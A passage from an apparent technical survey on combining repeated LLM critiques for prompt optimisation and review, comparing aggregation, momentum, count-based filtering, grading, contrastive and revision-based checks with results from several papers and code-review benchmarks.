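| CommitmentBank (56) | 68.5 | 81.7 (3.17) | 84.2 (2.02) | 84.2 (3.73) | 85.7 (3.54) |

Aggregation alone raised accuracy on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points. The gain on Penguins is not statistically significant (p = 0.083), while the p-values for the other four tasks range from 0.020 to 0.044. None of the gains would pass a strict correction for running five tests, which requires p below 0.01, but gains on all five tasks would be unlikely if aggregation did nothing.

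Most of the gains are small when counted in correct answers. The Biosses test has only 40 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points is fewer than two extra correct answers. On Penguins, the gain is less than one correct answer out of 79. Geometric Shapes is the exception, with about 11 more correct answers out of 200.

The paper's headline gains, 4.9% to 21.5%, are larger because they combine the effects of aggregation and the success signal, and because they are relative. For example, the rise from 52.1 to 63.3 on Geometric Shapes is 11.2 percentage points, or 21.5% of the baseline.

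The spread across seeds also fell on all five tasks, by 30% to 51%. If the judge's sampling noise were the only source of spread, and merging worked like averaging, six critiques would cut the standard deviation by 59% (1 − 1/√6). The actual reduction should be smaller because the choice of batch, the rewriting and the search are also random. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and no single task's reduction is significant by the usual test for comparing two variances, so the consistent fall across tasks is stronger evidence than any one figure.

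Aggregation increased the number of API calls by about 2% to 4%. On Geometric Shapes, the average rose from 11,264 to 11,731. The increase is small because using six critiques instead of one adds only five critique calls and one merging call to each update, while scoring a candidate prompt on that task takes 100 calls, one per validation example. The cost may rise by more than 4%, since a call that writes a critique usually costs more than one that names a shape.

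The success signal alone did better than aggregation alone on four tasks and equally well on CommitmentBank. It also reduced the number of calls, by 3.2% on Geometric Shapes. Adding aggregation to the success signal improved results by a further 0.8 to 2.2 points, but on four of the five tasks this gain was smaller than the one from adding aggregation to PromptAgent alone.

### Moving a prompt to a newer model

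Prompts tuned for one model often need more work before they suit another. Davari and colleagues started with the prompts they had optimised for GPT-3.5-turbo and ran up to 15 further rounds with GPT-4o. They reduced K to 2, citing GPT-4o's higher price and preliminary experiments in which more critiques helped little. They also used the success signal from the first round onward, since the prompts already had content worth keeping.

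| Task | Transferred prompt | PromptAgent alone | With aggregation | With success signal | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Judgment | 74.2 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 58.2 | 75.1 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| Penguins | 95.8 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Biosses | 72.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| CommitmentBank | 80.3 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 87.5 |

PromptAgent alone made three of the five transferred prompts worse. Aggregation scored higher than PromptAgent alone on all five, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, though the differences on Causal Judgment and Penguins are not significant. On Penguins, accuracy after 15 rounds with aggregation (94.2%) was still lower than before optimisation (95.8%). Merging two critiques of the failures evidently did not stop rewrites from removing instructions that worked. With the success signal, accuracy rose to 96.7%.

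The success signal beat aggregation on all five tasks this time. The standard deviation fell on four tasks but rose slightly on CommitmentBank, from 2.13 to 2.31, so the effect was less uniform than with GPT-3.5-turbo.

Two details suggest caution about the small differences. The reported p-value and effect size for aggregation on Penguins are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error. With K = 2, each update needs only two extra calls, yet the total number of calls on Geometric Shapes rose by 4.7%, slightly more than with K = 6. The search must also have taken a different course, so the change in total calls doesn't measure only the calls added by aggregation.

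### Dilution

Adding more critiques eventually stops improving the directive. Davari and colleagues varied the number of critiques, K, from 2 to 10 with GPT-3.5-turbo, using only failures and eight rounds of optimisation. Two critiques helped little. Accuracy then improved up to about six critiques on all five tasks, and fell at eight and ten. They found the merged feedback from the larger sets so general that it no longer specified what the rewriting model should change.

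This dilution occurs because a short directive has room for only a few points, and a vague statement can cover more critiques than a precise one. In the email example, "go by the customer's request" covers four of the six critiques, while "read each email carefully" would cover all six but is useless. An aggregator meant to represent every critique will produce more of these vague phrases as the number of critiques grows.

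Averaging independent scores produces no such peak, so the peak at K = 6 probably reflects a limit of the summarising model, and a better aggregator might move it. Davari and colleagues inferred from reading the summaries that they had become diluted, but did not measure how specific they were. They also chose K = 6 on the same five tasks they used for the main results, which may have inflated those results slightly.

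*Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar loss with DeepSeek-V3.1, a newer model. The agents in the study keep a playbook, a growing list of lessons that they read before each task. After an attempt, a model writes a reflection on what went wrong or right, and another call merges a batch of reflections into new playbook entries. On Formula, a set of calculations from company filings, merging one reflection at a time gave 264 entries and 87.0% accuracy, while merging 100 at a time gave 21 entries and 72.5% accuracy.

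All the reflections fitted within the model's context window, so none had been cut off. The aggregator kept general reminders but lost specific instructions, such as those on rounding or exceptions to particular formulas. Li and colleagues also counted how often each entry helped. On Formula, 19 entries had helped at least three times with single reflections, but none had with batches of 100.

Larger batches also mean fewer updates, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to merging. Li and colleagues' method, Combee, splits n reflections into about √n groups, merges each group separately and then merges the results, so no single call has too much to merge. On Formula, it reached 85.5% with batches of 84, even though it updated the playbook about as rarely as the method that used batches of 100. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from merging too much in one call.

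Having a model condense the reflections in two stages before the final merge did not help. Accuracy on Formula was only 72.5% at the same batch size, and the details were lost before the final call.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by operating simulated apps, scores rose and then fell as batches grew, as they had in Davari and colleagues' test. The average score was 53.3 with no playbook, 58.1 with single reflections, 65.4 with batches of 10 and 55.7 with batches of 40. Scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, did not follow this pattern. Batches of 5 did worse than batches of 10 or 30, but the test had only 29 tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the ranking.

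The peaks at six critiques and ten reflections are not directly comparable. Davari and colleagues merged repeated critiques of the same failures, and these critiques overlap heavily. The reflections in *Combee* concern different tasks, so a valuable lesson may appear only once, and a summary that favours repeated points is especially likely to omit it.

### Larger batches and the context limit

Repeated critiques of one batch can remove only some of the noise in a directive, because the batch is itself a random selection of examples. If critiques were numbers, the variance of the average of K critiques would be

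V_batch + V_judge/K,

where V_batch is the variance due to the choice of examples and V_judge is the variance between runs on the same examples. Raising K has no effect on V_batch. If a batch happens to contain three emails about missing parcels, all six critiques will probably concentrate on missing parcels, however rare they are in the shop's inbox.

Ding and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, putting more examples into each batch, using TextGrad on algebra problems. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems and GPT-4o wrote the critiques. In one set of runs, where every update used the whole training set, accuracy rose until the set had 50 examples and then declined as they added more.

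The critic's advice got worse before the examples reached the hard limit on length, while it could still read all the text. Ding and colleagues call this earlier decline an "implicit context wall". GPT-4o can read 128,000 tokens at once. Each example took about 910 tokens (150 for the problem, 700 for the model's attempt and 60 for the correct working), which would allow roughly 140 examples. In practice, 110 fitted, because the prompt and the instructions also need space.

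Smaller batches made better use of the data. With batches of 10 drawn from 350 examples, accuracy was more than one percentage point above the best result with full batches. But small batches also made progress erratic. In one run with batches of 5, validation accuracy was more than 20 points higher after the 56th update than after the 24th. Progress was only slightly steadier with batches of 10, and batches larger than that scored lower on the test.

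Dilution and the context wall limit different inputs. Davari and colleagues gave the aggregator more critiques of the same examples, while Ding and colleagues gave the critic more examples. In both cases, a single model call had to extract a short piece of advice from more and more text, and the advice got worse before the text filled the context window.

### Pooling feedback across rounds

Spreading the pooling over several rounds avoids the large input. In ordinary training, a technique called momentum adds part of the previous updates to each new one, so that a single odd batch cannot push the model far off course. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, adapted this to critiques. They had found that standard TextGrad runs could end up far apart when only the random seed changed. Their rule for the combined feedback is

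G_final = G_current + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + γ³G₃,

where G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the last three critiques, most recent first, and γ is a number below 1, such as 0.9, that gives older critiques less weight.

The program shows the rewriting model the current critique and the previous three, and asks it to pay more attention to the recent ones. It does this instead of computing the sum because text can't be multiplied by a weight such as 0.9. On two sets of maths problems, BigGSM and MGSM, prompts reached a stable level of accuracy in fewer steps with this addition. Peng and colleagues tested it with three seeds and measured speed rather than final accuracy.

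Unlike repeated critiques of the current batch, past critiques cover other batches. But they address earlier versions of the prompt, so a complaint from two rounds ago may concern a sentence that no longer exists, and the rewriting model has to detect this. Each critique kept also lengthens the input, so dilution remains a risk.

Ding and colleagues avoid longer inputs by sampling from the past instead of summarising it. Their method stores each earlier prompt p_τ with its critique g_τ and its average validation score s_τ. It then draws the next prompt from a mixture,

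p_next ~ Σ α_τ P(· | p_τ, g_τ), with α_τ proportional to exp(s_τ),

so that prompts with better scores are more likely to shape the next one. One variant shortlists five past prompts, retests them on fresh examples and rewrites the best. The other changes the source at random between the shortlisted prompts while writing, so one part of the new prompt may draw on one critique and the next part on another. No call ever has to read all five.

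On six benchmarks, TextGrad averaged 72.96% when each step built on the latest prompt, and 72.39% when it returned to the best prompt so far after a bad step. The two variants with momentum averaged 74.12% and 74.59%. Ding and colleagues report gains of 1.73 and 2.20 points over the weaker TextGrad result. Over the stronger one, the gains are 1.16 and 1.63 points. Better selection may explain part of this improvement, because the method uses validation scores as well as pooled advice.

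*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) uses a written record as momentum. After each round, a model updates a document that lists what changed and why, which playbook entries seem to work and which suspected problems remain unconfirmed. The model that edits the playbook reads this document, but the critic does not. This keeps earlier conclusions from influencing the new critiques and making their errors more alike.

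Tests with two agent models on four sets of test tasks compared using the record with a method that bases each update on a single critique and keeps no such record. With the record, scores were higher in five of the eight comparisons, by up to 7.2 points, and lower in three, by up to 2.4.

### Does merging filter out mistakes?

None of Davari and colleagues' ablations shows that filtering causes the gains. An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to find out what it contributes. Theirs varied the number of critiques, and more critiques give the aggregator both more opportunity to spot outliers and more content to choose from. Six critiques may contain a useful point that a single critique misses.

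The calculation below shows how much these explanations differ. It assumes independent runs and compares an aggregator that keeps every point with one that keeps only points found in at least four of six critiques.

| Type of point | Chance it appears in one critique | In at least one of six | In at least four of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and useful | 80% | almost 100% | 90% |
| Rare and useful | 33% | 91% | 10% |
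| Rare and mistaken | 10% | 47% | 0.1% |

Keeping every point nearly triples the chance that a rare useful one gets through, but also lets in far more mistakes. A strict filter removes almost all the rare mistakes, along with most of the rare useful points. Either approach could raise overall accuracy, and both could reduce the spread between runs because six critiques together vary less than one. The results in Davari and colleagues' tables are compatible with both approaches.

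The GPT-4o experiment gives some reason to think that merging critiques helps by adding content rather than by filtering outliers. Accuracy rose on all five tasks with K = 2, where a point made in only one critique has half the votes and so is hardly an outlier. The aggregator could have kept only the points that both critiques made, but that would be a very severe filter, and a fuller set of suggestions seems at least as likely an explanation.

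The merging call might also help even if K were 1, because it turns a rambling critique into a short instruction, which could be easier for the rewriting model to follow. Davari and colleagues did not test this. They also left joining the critiques end to end, and voting on points, to future work. The most direct test would be to insert a known mistake into one critique and a known good point into another, and count how often each appeared in the directive.

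In *Combee*, Li and colleagues protected individual lessons from being lost by copying each reflection and shuffling the copies, so that every lesson had two chances of being kept, in different groups. On Formula, this raised accuracy from 80.3% to 85.7% with one prompt-learning method and from 82.5% to 85.5% with another. Further copies brought no consistent benefit. Choosing one representative reflection from each cluster of similar ones, which removes repetition, did much worse than *Combee*. This suggests that losing specific advice can be a bigger problem than repetition, but the lessons came from different tasks, so the result doesn't show that an aggregator should keep every stray remark about a single piece of work.

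The finished prompts from the full method also contain details that a good filter would presumably remove. The optimised Biosses prompt includes an instruction to consider the role of miRNA (a type of genetic molecule) and GEFs (a family of proteins), whichever two sentences the model is comparing. The optimised Penguins prompt includes a table of three penguins, although the sample question in the paper's appendix has four. Both details seem to be left over from particular training examples.

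Keeping only what the critiques agree on would not remove such details, because all K critiques describe the same batch. A protein that features in two of the failures may well appear in most of the critiques and so count as consensus. The rewriting call could also have copied the details directly from the batch, which is also in its input. A larger K would not remove them in either case.

### Evidence from models of 2026

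The peak at K = 6 is a poor guide to current systems because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were already old when the 2026 version of the paper appeared. A stronger judge may produce more consistent critiques, which would leave less noise for merging to remove. A stronger aggregator may handle more critiques before its advice becomes vague.

Vassilyev and colleagues ran a related test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the critiques and edited the playbook, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the tasks. In the baseline, each failed attempt led to one critique and one edit. In the batched version, Opus criticised up to three failures separately, then merged the critiques into one set of edits, a step meant to keep recurring patterns and drop one-off anomalies. Each critique concerned a different failure, so the test measures pooling across examples, not repeated sampling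 of the same judgement.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed or answered correctly. BrowseComp+ involves web research, and RewardBench2 involves ranking responses.

| Test | Flash Lite, one critique | Flash Lite, up to three merged | Nano, one critique | Nano, up to three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 83.3 | 88.7 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 69.1 | 71.2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
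| BrowseComp+ | 37.3 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| RewardBench2 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 62.7 | 63.6 |

Merging critiques helped in six comparisons and hurt in both comparisons on BrowseComp+. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that the failures there were too varied, so the model that edited the playbook had to reconcile competing advice. If so, even three critiques can be too many when they have little in common. But the largest drop was nine questions out of 150, which could plausibly be due to chance.

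A further experiment complicates that explanation. Vassilyev and colleagues combined batching with their other additions, then removed one at a time. Removing batching raised Flash Lite's score on BrowseComp+ from 37.3% to 40.0% but lowered Nano's from 51.3% to 36.7%. This kind of merging had slightly hurt Nano when used alone, but here it added almost 15 points. Its value evidently depends on what else is in the loop, perhaps because the written record and the other additions help the editing model sort out conflicting advice.

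Results were steadier in another variant, where the critic learned from successes as well as failures. The agent attempted each task three times, and whenever some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic was given one of each. Scores beat the baseline in seven of eight comparisons and fell 0.1 points below it in the other. The largest gain was on RewardBench2, where Nano went from 62.7% to 77.8%. A successful attempt at the same task shows what the agent did differently, so the critic has less need to guess which step caused the failure. This method requires two extra attempts at every task, which for a long web search can take far more compute than extra critiques.

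## Telling a mistaken outlier from a rare good point

The simplest filter drops any point that only a few critiques make. In the shop's email example, it would have dropped both the harmful advice in critique 5 and the correct remark in critique 6.

### Matching points that mean the same thing

A program that counts points has to split each critique into separate points and then match the ones that mean the same thing. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on both tasks, using reviews of scientific papers, and found it was better at splitting. Of the points GPT-4 extracted, 97.7% were correct, and it found 96.0% of the points that were there. On 12,035 pairs of points that people had also judged, 77.7% of GPT-4's matches were correct, and it found 87.8% of the true matches.

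Newer models seem to do better. *GoodPoint* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 achieved F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.867 on pairs of human comments and 0.906 on pairs of one human and one AI comment. GPT-4 scored 0.824 in the older test, but the two tests used different comments, so the comparison is rough.

Some cases have no obvious right answer. *MARG* (2024) gives the example of a human reviewer who suggests "Evaluate on more datasets", while the AI review contains several comments that each recommend a different dataset. MARG's matcher rates how closely two comments are related and which is more specific. It accepts an AI comment as a match only if it is at least as specific as the human one, so all the AI comments can match the single broad request. With ten AI critiques and no human review, a developer needs another rule. Counting a broad request as a vote for every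 dataset adds one vote to each. If it counts for none, each dataset may have only one vote, and the filter will then drop them all even though every critique included a request for more data.

Two matchers can also produce similar totals while differing on the individual matches. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of human reviewers' criticisms also appeared in AI reviews. The share was 0.37 with a language model as the matcher, 0.36 with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and 0.13 when only the words were compared. But agreement between the language model and embeddings on individual matches was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. The choice between those two hardly matters for a total, but it can matter for a filter, which acts on individual points.

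In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) found a much larger disagreement. They asked two models for the probability that an AI-generated concern about a paper was the same as one a human reviewer had raised, and counted 0.7 or more as a match. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 660 of 45,568 pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash matched eight. Parsa and Rezaei think the gap is specific to the setups they tested. Still, a developer who switches to a new matching model should check some pairs by hand and reset the cut-off.

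Matching errors change which points survive. Suppose a judge mentions a real fault in 20% of its runs, and the filter keeps any point that at least two of ten critiques make. With perfect matching, the fault survives 62% of the time. If half of the mentions use a wording that the matcher treats as a separate point, at least one version survives only 47% of the time.

Wrongly merging points has the opposite effect. If four unrelated false points each have a 5% chance of appearing in a critique, each survives 9% of the time when counted separately. If the matcher lumps them together as "problems with the evaluation", the group survives 58% of the time.

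Even when a program groups concerns correctly, it can lose a point by keeping the wrong wording of it. Parsa and Rezaei started with 256 concerns per paper, which together covered 79% of the human reviewers' issues, weighted by seriousness. They grouped the concerns into 32 clusters and kept one from each. The best possible selection would have covered 76%, but the selections by models without access to the human reviews covered only 40% and 44%. In about half of the clusters that contained a human reviewer's issue, only one concern captured it.

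This loss is probably smaller for repeated runs of one judge. Parsa and Rezaei's system is designed to remove near-duplicates before clustering, so their clusters hold related points as well as rewordings. Still, the loss suggests giving the aggregator several wordings from each group, not just one.

### A threshold applied to ten critiques

Suppose now that the matching is perfect, the ten critiques are independent samples, and each point has a fixed chance p of appearing in any one of them. The chance that at least two critiques make the point is

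1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹,

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no mention and of exactly one. For p = 0.2 this is 1 − 0.107 − 0.268, or about 0.62. The table gives the results for three kinds of point and several thresholds.

| Type of point | Chance in one critique | Kept if made at least once | At least twice | At least three times | At least five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle real fault | 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% | 3% |
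| Random false point | 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Habitual false point | 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 83% |

As in the earlier example with six critiques, a strict threshold removes most rare points, whether they are right or wrong. But even at a threshold of five, the judge's habitual mistake gets through 83% of the time, so raising the threshold removes the rare insight long before it removes that mistake.

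Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because no rule based on counts alone can distinguish the habitual mistake from an obvious real fault that the judge also mentions in 60% of its runs.

A low threshold has a different drawback, because a judge can usually be wrong in more ways than it can be right. If there are 20 possible random false points for one subtle fault, keeping every point includes about eight false ones on average. Keeping only points with at least two votes reduces that to 1.7 and includes the real fault 62% of the time. Even then, a point with exactly two votes is about five times as likely to be false as real.

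More critiques make random mistakes easier to filter out. With 50 critiques and a threshold of six, the subtle fault passes the filter about 95% of the time and each random false point about 4% of the time. But this takes five times as many runs, and the habitual mistake still passes because it will appear in about 30 of the 50 critiques.

### When counting works

Counting needs nothing beyond the samples, and it works well on some tasks. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, applied it to answers instead of critiques. They sampled 50 answers to each question, split them into sentences or list items, and clustered those that matched. They dropped the clusters below a minimum size and combined the rest into one answer.

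One of their tests, QAMPARI, consists of questions whose answers are lists drawn from Wikipedia. The table shows results for ChatGPT, with precision and recall in per cent.

| Method | Items per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 5.2 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| Items from large enough clusters | 7.1 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| The same number of clusters, chosen at random | 7.1 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
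| Items that a Wikipedia passage supports | 40.8 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

Items that recurred were about twice as likely to be right as items chosen at random. Counting recurrences also gave a better balance of precision and recall than checking each item against five retrieved Wikipedia passages and accepting it if at least one supported it. The retrieval check accepted many more wrong items, but it also found more of the right ones. On two tests with longer written answers, the methods performed about equally well.

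Counting still missed many correct items. The 50 answers together contained enough of them for a recall of 40.1%, and the filter reached about half of that. Raising the minimum cluster size increased precision and reduced recall, as expected from the threshold arithmetic.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses the same kind of filter to choose training examples. It explicitly assumes that statements which recur across a model's answers are more often true than rare ones. This is plausible for lists of facts, because wrong answers can be spread over many different names while the right ones recur.

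Relying on agreement is less safe for critiques, because a stock complaint such as "the paper needs more experiments" fits almost any paper and can recur whether or not it is justified. *GoodPoint* treats agreement between human reviewers as a sign that a point is important, but only if the point is also valid and actionable.

### Grading every point with a stronger model

A model that grades each point on its merits can keep a good point that only one critique makes. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this approach called MultiCritique. Four models (GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B) criticise the same answer sentence by sentence. Each model has to locate each flaw, describe it, suggest a fix, name the criterion it falls under and rate its severity.

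GPT-4 then reads all four critiques and puts every point into one of seven categories, each with a penalty:

- correct and helpful (0)
- right about the flaw but wrong about its severity (1)
- reasonable, but with a suggestion that wouldn't improve the answer (1)
- filed under the wrong criterion (2)
- inaccurate in its description of the flaw (4)
- harmful or unreasonable in its suggestion (4)
- critical of a sentence that has no such flaw (5)

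In a final call, GPT-4 merges the good points about the same sentence, fixes some of the flawed ones and drops the rest. It is instructed to grade a repeated point on its content, so the number of critiques that contain a point has no formal weight. The four critiques of each answer contain about 15 points in total, and the merged critique contains about four.

Lan and colleagues trained a small model to write critiques like the merged ones, rather than giving the merged critiques directly to a model revising its work. They also trained other copies of the small model, each on critiques written by a single model. On a ten-point scale, critiques from the copy trained on merged examples scored 5.17, against 5.07 for the copy trained on GPT-4's critiques and 4.84 to 5.01 for the rest. When other models used the critiques to revise maths and coding answers, 20.9% of revisions passed with critiques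 from the copy trained on merged examples, against 18.4% with the copy trained on GPT-4's critiques and 17.5% to 19.0% with the others.

These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show how much of them comes from the grading, since using four critics could help by itself. GPT-4 also gave the scores on the ten-point scale, so they might be biased towards critiques that GPT-4 had selected and rewritten.

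The method needs a grader that is more reliable than the judges it grades. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four critics, but it had no such advantage when grading its own points. It had a reference answer for most tasks, but it had written that answer itself.

Lan and colleagues checked GPT-4's grading by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B repeat it on 200 examples. The two models agreed with GPT-4 on whether a point was correct 71% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that other models can do the grading. But each model disagreed with GPT-4 on more than a quarter of the points, and in each of those cases one of the two graders must have been wrong.

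Parsa and Rezaei's results are more discouraging, even with newer models. The scores that a Qwen model gave to individual concerns had a correlation of only 0.158 with the concerns' usefulness. A concern counted as useful only if it matched an issue that human reviewers had raised, so good points that the reviewers missed did not count, and the true correlation may be higher. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose from unlabelled pools of its own and another model's concerns, it picked its own 319 times out of 320, so a grader like that would filter points by author rather than by quality.

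### Contrasting a strong and a weak model

In *CLEAR* (Rufail, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a strong model and a weak one (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo in the main tests) each criticised the same draft in at most 50 words. A further model call compared the two critiques and wrote a third, also of at most 50 words, giving slightly more weight to the strong model's. GPT-4o then revised the draft, and the cycle usually ran three times.

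The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which generates text by favouring words that the strong model rates much more highly than the weak one. Applied to critiques, this would reverse the logic of counting, because a point that only the strong model makes could be the most valuable, while a point that both make might be something any model would say. However, CLEAR only instructs the model to contrast the feedback and produce "more relevant evaluations and advice", leaving it to decide what to do with a point that appears in only one set of feedback.

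CLEAR solved 96.8% of school-level maths problems, compared with 86.0% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step without feedback and 96.0% for ThoughtSculpt, a method that searches through many revisions. On harder problems, CLEAR solved 78.1%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o and 66.0% for ThoughtSculpt. Neither test included revision with GPT-4o's feedback alone, so the results don't show what the weak model contributed.

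Rufail and colleagues also tried two copies of the same model instead of a strong model and a weak one. They measured the similarity of the feedback texts on 200 examples and found little new in the contrasted feedback. They report that this worsened CLEAR's performance. Sampling a judge twice also amounts to using two copies of one model, so the finding counts against using a contrast step on repeated samples. But similarity between whole texts is a crude measure, because two critiques can be 95% alike and still differ in their most important sentence.

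The method needs a second model that differs from the first in a useful way. Rufail and colleagues acknowledge that it does worse when both models' feedback is wrong. It also has trouble with a false point that only the strong model makes, because this looks just like a good point that the weak model was unable to make.

### Testing a critique by revising the work

Another option is to follow the critique and see whether the work improves. In *MMC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with models that answer questions about images. They asked a model to compare a wrong chain of reasoning with a correct one that began the same way, starting from the step where they diverged, and to explain the mistake. The model that had made the mistake then used this critique to revise its answer ten times. Liu and colleagues kept the critique as a training example if at least three of the revisions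 reached the known correct answer.

On MathVista, a set of maths questions with pictures, the answering model scored 58.9% with an untrained critic. Training the critic on unfiltered critiques raised this to 63.3%, and filtering them raised it to 64.8%. Also teaching the critic to score answers, so that the loop could stop once an answer looked right, raised it to 68.1%. Filtering added 1.5 points, less than either of the other changes.

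A threshold of three in ten is fairly easy to pass by luck. If a model corrects its answer in 20% of revisions even when the critique is useless, a useless critique will pass 32% of the time. A good critique that raises the success rate to 50% will pass 95% of the time. Running ten more revisions without the critique would show how much of the success is luck, but the filter Liu and colleagues describe doesn't include this comparison.

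A critique can also pass by giving away the answer. Liu and colleagues write that the critic in a rival method, Critic-V, often gives the correct answer, so the other model only has to copy it. They write that their own critic avoids this, but in one of their printed examples, the question asks where a function reaches its maximum and the critique gives the answer, x = 3. Someone who wants advice that carries over to other questions would have to screen out such critiques separately.

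Good advice can fail the test if the model revising the work is too weak to use it. With the finished critic, a model with 7 billion parameters gained 7.1 percentage points on one set of maths questions, while a version with 2 billion gained only 0.5. The filter also judges each critique as a whole, so if a critique contains one decisive point and one false but harmless one, it keeps both.

Most importantly, the method needs a known answer or some other reliable check on the result. In a second stage of MultiCritique, Lan and colleagues instead used a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. They took pairs of critiques in which GPT-4's penalties favoured one by a clear margin. Four small models each revised the work eight times with each critique, and the pair stayed in the training data only if the favoured critique led to higher-scoring revisions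 on average.

The trained model's critiques scored 5.71 out of 10 before this stage. Further training on pairs that had passed the second check raised the score to 6.07, while training on unchecked pairs lowered it to 4.84, so GPT-4's grades alone were evidently too noisy. But a reward model also makes errors, so a critique might pass because it led to a flattering or padded revision rather than a better one.

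### Filtering with human preferences

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used existing labels showing which of two answers was better. Most labels came from people, though for maths problems the better answer was the correct one. Their method, Critic-RM, has a model write ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. It keeps the pair of answers only if the answer labelled better has the higher average score.

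This filter keeps or removes all the critiques for a pair of answers together. Suppose each answer has three critiques instead of ten, and the better answer scores 8, 7 and 3 while the worse one scores 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 6 and 5, so the filter keeps all six critiques, including the one that gave the better answer a 3. If the worse answer had the higher average, the filter would remove all six, including the good ones.

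A habitual mistake can also pass unnoticed. If the judge criticises every answer as too short and takes off two points each time, both averages fall by two and the comparison doesn't change. A critique can also lead to the right score for the wrong reason, and checking against the label won't reveal this because the label records which answer people preferred but not why.

Yu and colleagues therefore tried two versions of a second step. In one, a model summarises the critiques, keeping the most common reasonable feedback. In the other, it grades each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two. This comes close to comparing merging and selecting directly. Reward models trained on the results scored 89.6% and 90.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the same answers without critiques scored 86.4%.

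Selecting also led on a second test, by 74.7% to 73.0%, but summarising led on a third, by 67.9% to 66.2%. Summarising was slightly ahead on CriticBench, which tests the critiques themselves, by 88.3 to 87.9. These results give no clear reason to prefer either method.

Because human labels are expensive and a new essay has none, the filter is mainly a way to train a better judge, like the revision test in *MMC*. A developer who samples that judge ten times on a new essay still has to decide which of its points to believe.

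### Combining counts with checks

As a compromise, Thirukovalluru and colleagues suggest trusting the count for common points and verifying only the rare ones. To estimate how well this would work in the threshold example, suppose a checking model approves 80% of real points and 30% of false ones, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The table shows how often each kind of point would survive from ten critiques.

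| Rule | Subtle real fault (20%) | Obvious real fault (60%) | Random false point (5%) | Habitual false point (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep points made at least twice | 62% | almost 100% | 9% | almost 100% |
| Keep points made at least five times | 3% | 83% | under 0.01% | 83% |
| Keep points made at least five times, and check the others | 72% | 97% | 12% | 88% |
| Check every point | 71% | 80% | 12% | 30% |

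Checking only the rare points saves most of the subtle faults but does nothing about a habitual mistake, which usually has enough votes to skip the check. Checking every point cuts the habitual mistake's survival rate from 88% to 30%, but also discards a fifth of the obvious real faults. A developer could reduce this loss by sending rejected common points to a person instead of deleting them.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the checker's errors are unrelated to the judge's. A checker that tends to make the same mistake as the judge might approve it 90% of the time, even if every point is checked. A different model is therefore a better checker, and a check that doesn't rely on a model, such as running the code or looking up the date, is better still. Checking the common points adds little work, because there are usually far fewer of them than one-off remarks.

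## Pooled reviews of code and of scientific papers

Code review is a good place to test pooled critiques, because its records show which faults people found and which ones the programmer fixed. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits, and colleagues comment on it before the edits take effect. Many teams now also get comments from an AI judge.

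### Merging ten reviews of each change

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In half of them, human reviewers had pointed out faults that the programmers then fixed. These 500 requests average 1.9 faults each, or about 950 in total. The other half have no known faults, so any comment on them counts as a false alarm.

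Zeng and colleagues built the list of faults by having Gemini-2.5-Pro read the discussion of each request three times. They kept a request only if the three readings agreed, and then had two people check each request in a sample of those they kept. About 32% of the faults concern what the program does, and the rest concern matters such as how easy the code is to maintain, on which reviewers' tastes differ.

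Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, decides which of the known faults a judge's comments identify. Its decisions and those of three human experts agreed at about 0.7 or better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Repeated reviews by the same model overlapped very little. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, it found only 27 of the known faults in all five runs. That is still far more than we would expect if all faults were equally hard to find. Gemini-2.5-Flash finds about 14% of the faults in a single run, and if every fault had that chance of being found, the expected number common to five runs would be 950 × 0.14⁵, or about 0.05. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, which finds 23%, it would still be below one. Evidently a few faults are easy to find every time, but most finds vary from run to run.

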